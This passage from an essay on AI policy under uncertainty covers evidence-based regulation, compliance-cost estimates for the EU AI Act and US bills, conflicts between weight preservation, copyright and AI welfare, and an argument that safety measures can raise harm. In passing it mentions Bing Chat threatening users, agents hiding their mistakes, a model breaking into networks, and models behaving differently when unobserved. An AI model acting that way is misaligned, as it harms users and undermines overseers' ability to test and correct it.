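Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that opponents of regulation can delay it by saying lawmakers should wait for more evidence. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner,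 because that rule helps produce the missing evidence.

The loss table supports this distinction. If the losses again fall evenly over two periods, and research settles the question after the first, the expected loss in the first period is 15 with no rule, 13.5 with licensing and 7.75 with disclosure. Licensing is hardly better than waiting without a rule. Compared with disclosure, waiting adds 7.25 to the expected loss and gains nothing, since researchers can work at least as well under a disclosure law.

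Some evidence may never exist unless companies have a duty to produce it. Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant, released in 2023, sometimes threatened users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

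They list 15 process rules that would help, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one, a government AI institute. California has since added incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. One article that Casper and colleagues criticise, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, calls for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom they also quote as sceptics, support transparency rules. Both sides could therefore accept most of the 15 rules if these impose as little burden as Casper and colleagues expect.

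### Estimates of compliance costs

Most published estimates cover only what companies do to comply, and they vary with who made them. The think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that complying with the European Commission's original AI Act proposal could add 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system if the company met none of the requirements already. They assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk.

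The Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the proposal, estimated that it would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the centre had apparently applied the 17% to all investment in AI. If only a tenth of that investment is in high-risk systems, the same calculation gives about €3 billion, before subtracting the cost of what companies would have done anyway.

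A modest total can still be a heavy burden for a small firm. CEPS estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The German AI Association, an industry group, puts the annual cost of complying at €300,000, mostly for certification, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The Commission had estimated a maximum cost of €10,000 for companies, which is hard to reconcile with either figure. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, reports that the Commission now accepts that several of its early estimates could be too low.

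For general-purpose models, the percentages are much smaller. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model, with the largest models at the low end. The total was between €0.8 million and €1.4 million per model, covering salaries for five extra staff over several months, outside evaluations and paperwork. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, but it chose assumptions that raised its estimate, such as San Francisco salaries and the strictest draft then under negotiation. However, its percentages make the cost look smaller, because they compare the cost of compliance for one model with the price of chips that could train several. Compliance for the largest model comes to about 3.4% of a year's labour costs.

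American estimates are rougher. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Rinehart (2025) had several language models read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the work involved. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a company's first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. They cover the bill as it stood in June 2025. The version Hochul signed has the same scope as California's SB 53, including its $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). At $100.61 an hour, a wage California's economists have used for lawyers, the highest estimate of 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000, which is less than 0.06% of revenue for a company at the threshold.

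*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the same method to a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden. The government's estimate was 333 hours per company, while Claude estimated 1,140, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. Rinehart concludes that language models consistently predict higher costs than officials do, but ChatGPT's figure was lower. Official figures deserve little more trust than the models' estimates. Rinehart cites a 2018 federal review in which one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Analysts at the California Legislature listed some of the state's own costs under SB 53 as unknown but potentially significant.

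These costs may fall as AI takes over more of the work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future systems to run safety tests, compile reports and watch for incidents cheaply. The two generally take opposite sides on regulation, but they jointly propose an *automatability trigger*, which delays a rule until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. This would suit an expensive rule against a distant danger. But if dangerous models arrived before reliable compliance tools, the rule would start too late, so a drafter should add a fixed date by which it applies regardless.

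### Costs that the estimates leave out

Estimates of compliance costs leave out the value of what a company's staff would otherwise have built. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that this loss can grow larger than the cost of complying, because the returns on the lost investment would have compounded.

They also omit the harm that a weak rule fails to prevent. At a 30% chance of danger, 6 of disclosure's expected cost of 9.5 comes from the case where models are dangerous and licensing would have done better. Compliance costs are only part of the other 3.5. The Commission's estimate that its digital omnibus would save up to €429.5 million a year omits the same kind of harm. More than half of the saving came from ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and the Commission did not do a separate impact assessment of the proposal. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus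 is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided.

The costs of small hedges also add up. In a staff document, the European Commission (2025) accepts that accumulated rules have sometimes hurt competitiveness, and announces a check on the combined effect of the EU's digital laws. Suppose dangerous models would cause a loss of 100, and each of several hedges costs 5 and halves whatever harm remains. At a 30% chance of danger, the first hedge saves 15 on average, the second 7.5 and the third 3.75. The third saves less than it costs, but a committee that assessed it alone would expect it to save 15. Legislators should therefore compare whole packages of rules, and ask what each new duty adds to those already in force.

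A hedge can also let legislators avoid a decision they owe the public. No test result can settle whether novelists deserve payment for AI training, and voters can't judge representatives who never take a position. Raposo makes this kind of complaint about the EU's omnibus, which she thinks achieved only a delay. The delay didn't win much goodwill either. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reports that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. A legislature that hedges until a court rules can say what it is waiting for, but one that can't name anything is probably just avoiding the decision.

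Companies can exploit the same uncertainty to resist duties. Casper and colleagues describe how industries asked for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run such a campaign and later turned against it. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

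Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had industry ties that the article did not disclose. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't make its argument wrong. It would be more useful to ask anyone who wants more evidence what finding would be enough, and then write that finding into the statute as a trigger.

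### Hedges that collide

Some hedges conflict with each other. A company can keep the weights of retired models at little expense, in case any of those models has interests. But American copyright law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of models containing its work when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. If a court granted such a request, the company would have to destroy weights that a preservation rule required it to keep.

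The court could forbid the company to run, sell or copy the model, and order it to deposit a single encrypted copy with a custodian. The newspaper would lose little, because the model would no longer compete with it. But if the model is also dangerous, the risk of someone stealing the stored copy is a reason to delete it, separate from copyright and welfare. A statute that requires companies to preserve weights should therefore name the court or agency that can lift the duty and state what someone must prove to have it lifted.

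Welfare protections can also make it harder to restrict a risky system. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that near-future AI systems may have welfare, and that restricting their behaviour and training them with rewards and penalties could harm them. In 2025 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims found a "moderately strong" tension between AI safety and AI welfare. Safety researchers confine, monitor, deceive and alter models, which would raise serious ethical questions if the models were moral patients. *Understand, align, cooperate* responds that people who treat this as a choice between humans and machines overlook many measures that would protect both. One example would be a ban on a penalty signal that makes agents suffer and hide their mistakes.

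Other conflicts are harder to avoid. Testers may have to mislead a model to find out how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching, so a rule against deceiving models would prevent a valuable safety test.

Much depends on the order of the steps in a shutdown. If a welfare panel had to approve every halt and took three days, a model that was breaking into other companies' networks could continue for three more days. If officials could halt the model first, save its state, and give the panel 30 days to review the decision, the model would lose at most a month of running time to a mistaken halt. The panel should review a permanent deletion before it happens, because nobody can undo it.

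### Can safety measures make things worse?

The costs so far are money, delay and inadequate protection. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can also increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk would turn a few broken bones into a possible death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

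1. AI will eventually fail badly, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that people should expect AI to have reached by its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Suppose the harm from a failure doubles every year. Without safety measures, AI fails in 2030 and does 10 units of harm. Safety measures delay the failure until 2033, when it does 80 units, so they add 70 units of harm. If the measures also had some chance of preventing the failure for good, that chance would have to be above 87.5% for them to reduce the expected harm.

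Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices. They add that safety requires more precision than destruction, just as hitting a bullseye is harder than hitting the board. This makes perfect safety unlikely, but the measures may not need to be perfect. If the harm took three years to double, the measures would need only a better-than-even chance of preventing the failure.

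Another reply is to limit the harm a disaster does. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system is about to spread, but they doubt it would do much against the largest disasters. They concede that their argument is less clear for measures that both prevent a disaster and reduce its harm, as handles fixed to the rock can both prevent a climber's fall and soften it. Backup systems that keep a hospital running during a cyberattack mainly reduce harm, while the power to halt a model comes closer to doing both.

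Critics can also object that the first failure isn't all that matters. In the example, three more years of AI would be worth the extra 70 units of harm if they brought benefits of more than about 23 units a year. Cappelen and colleagues consider such calculations too speculative to rely on. They also doubt that people would learn enough from one disaster to prevent the next, though they admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks a serious failure would end the climbing for good.

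The third premise is the weakest when applied to legislation. Some rules do work like chalk. One example would be a safety certificate that reassures investors without making the model any safer, since Cappelen and colleagues note that AI which seems safe attracts more funding. But incident reports reveal small failures early, while there is still time to stop. Even someone who accepts all four premises has little reason to leave AI unregulated. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

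### When to bet on one answer

People who are certain of a catastrophe, or who have strong enough evidence for either answer, have no reason to hedge. In the loss table, disclosure is the best choice only if the probability of danger is between about 8% and 56%. At 90%, its expected loss is 36.5, compared with 21 for licensing. At 2%, it is 5.7, compared with 2 for no rule. To justify not hedging, the evidence should be strong enough to persuade people who didn't already hold the view, since people on both sides are often confident without it.

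Betting also makes sense when a mistake is easy to reverse. At a 30% chance of danger, choosing disclosure over no rule saves 14.5 units if the choice is permanent. If the truth came out after a tenth of the time and the legislature corrected the rule at once, disclosure would save only 1.45 units, and setting up the reporting system might cost more than that. Of the three contested questions, copyright comes closest to this case. A legislature that exempts AI training and regrets it can repeal the exemption and charge for later use, though authors may never recover what they lost in the meantime. By contrast, nobody can take back a dangerous model's weights after they are published, or restore a possibly conscious model after every copy is deleted.

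A bet is also better than a middle option that fails whichever way the question resolves. Suppose legislators can't agree on licensing, so they require licences from half of the developers. If models are dangerous, the exempt half can still cause a catastrophe, for a loss of perhaps 90. If models are not dangerous, licensing half the industry loses 15. At a 30% chance of danger, the expected loss is 37.5, compared with 30 for no rule and 27 for full licensing. Tossing a coin between those two would be better, with an expected loss of 60 if models are dangerous and 15 if they are not.
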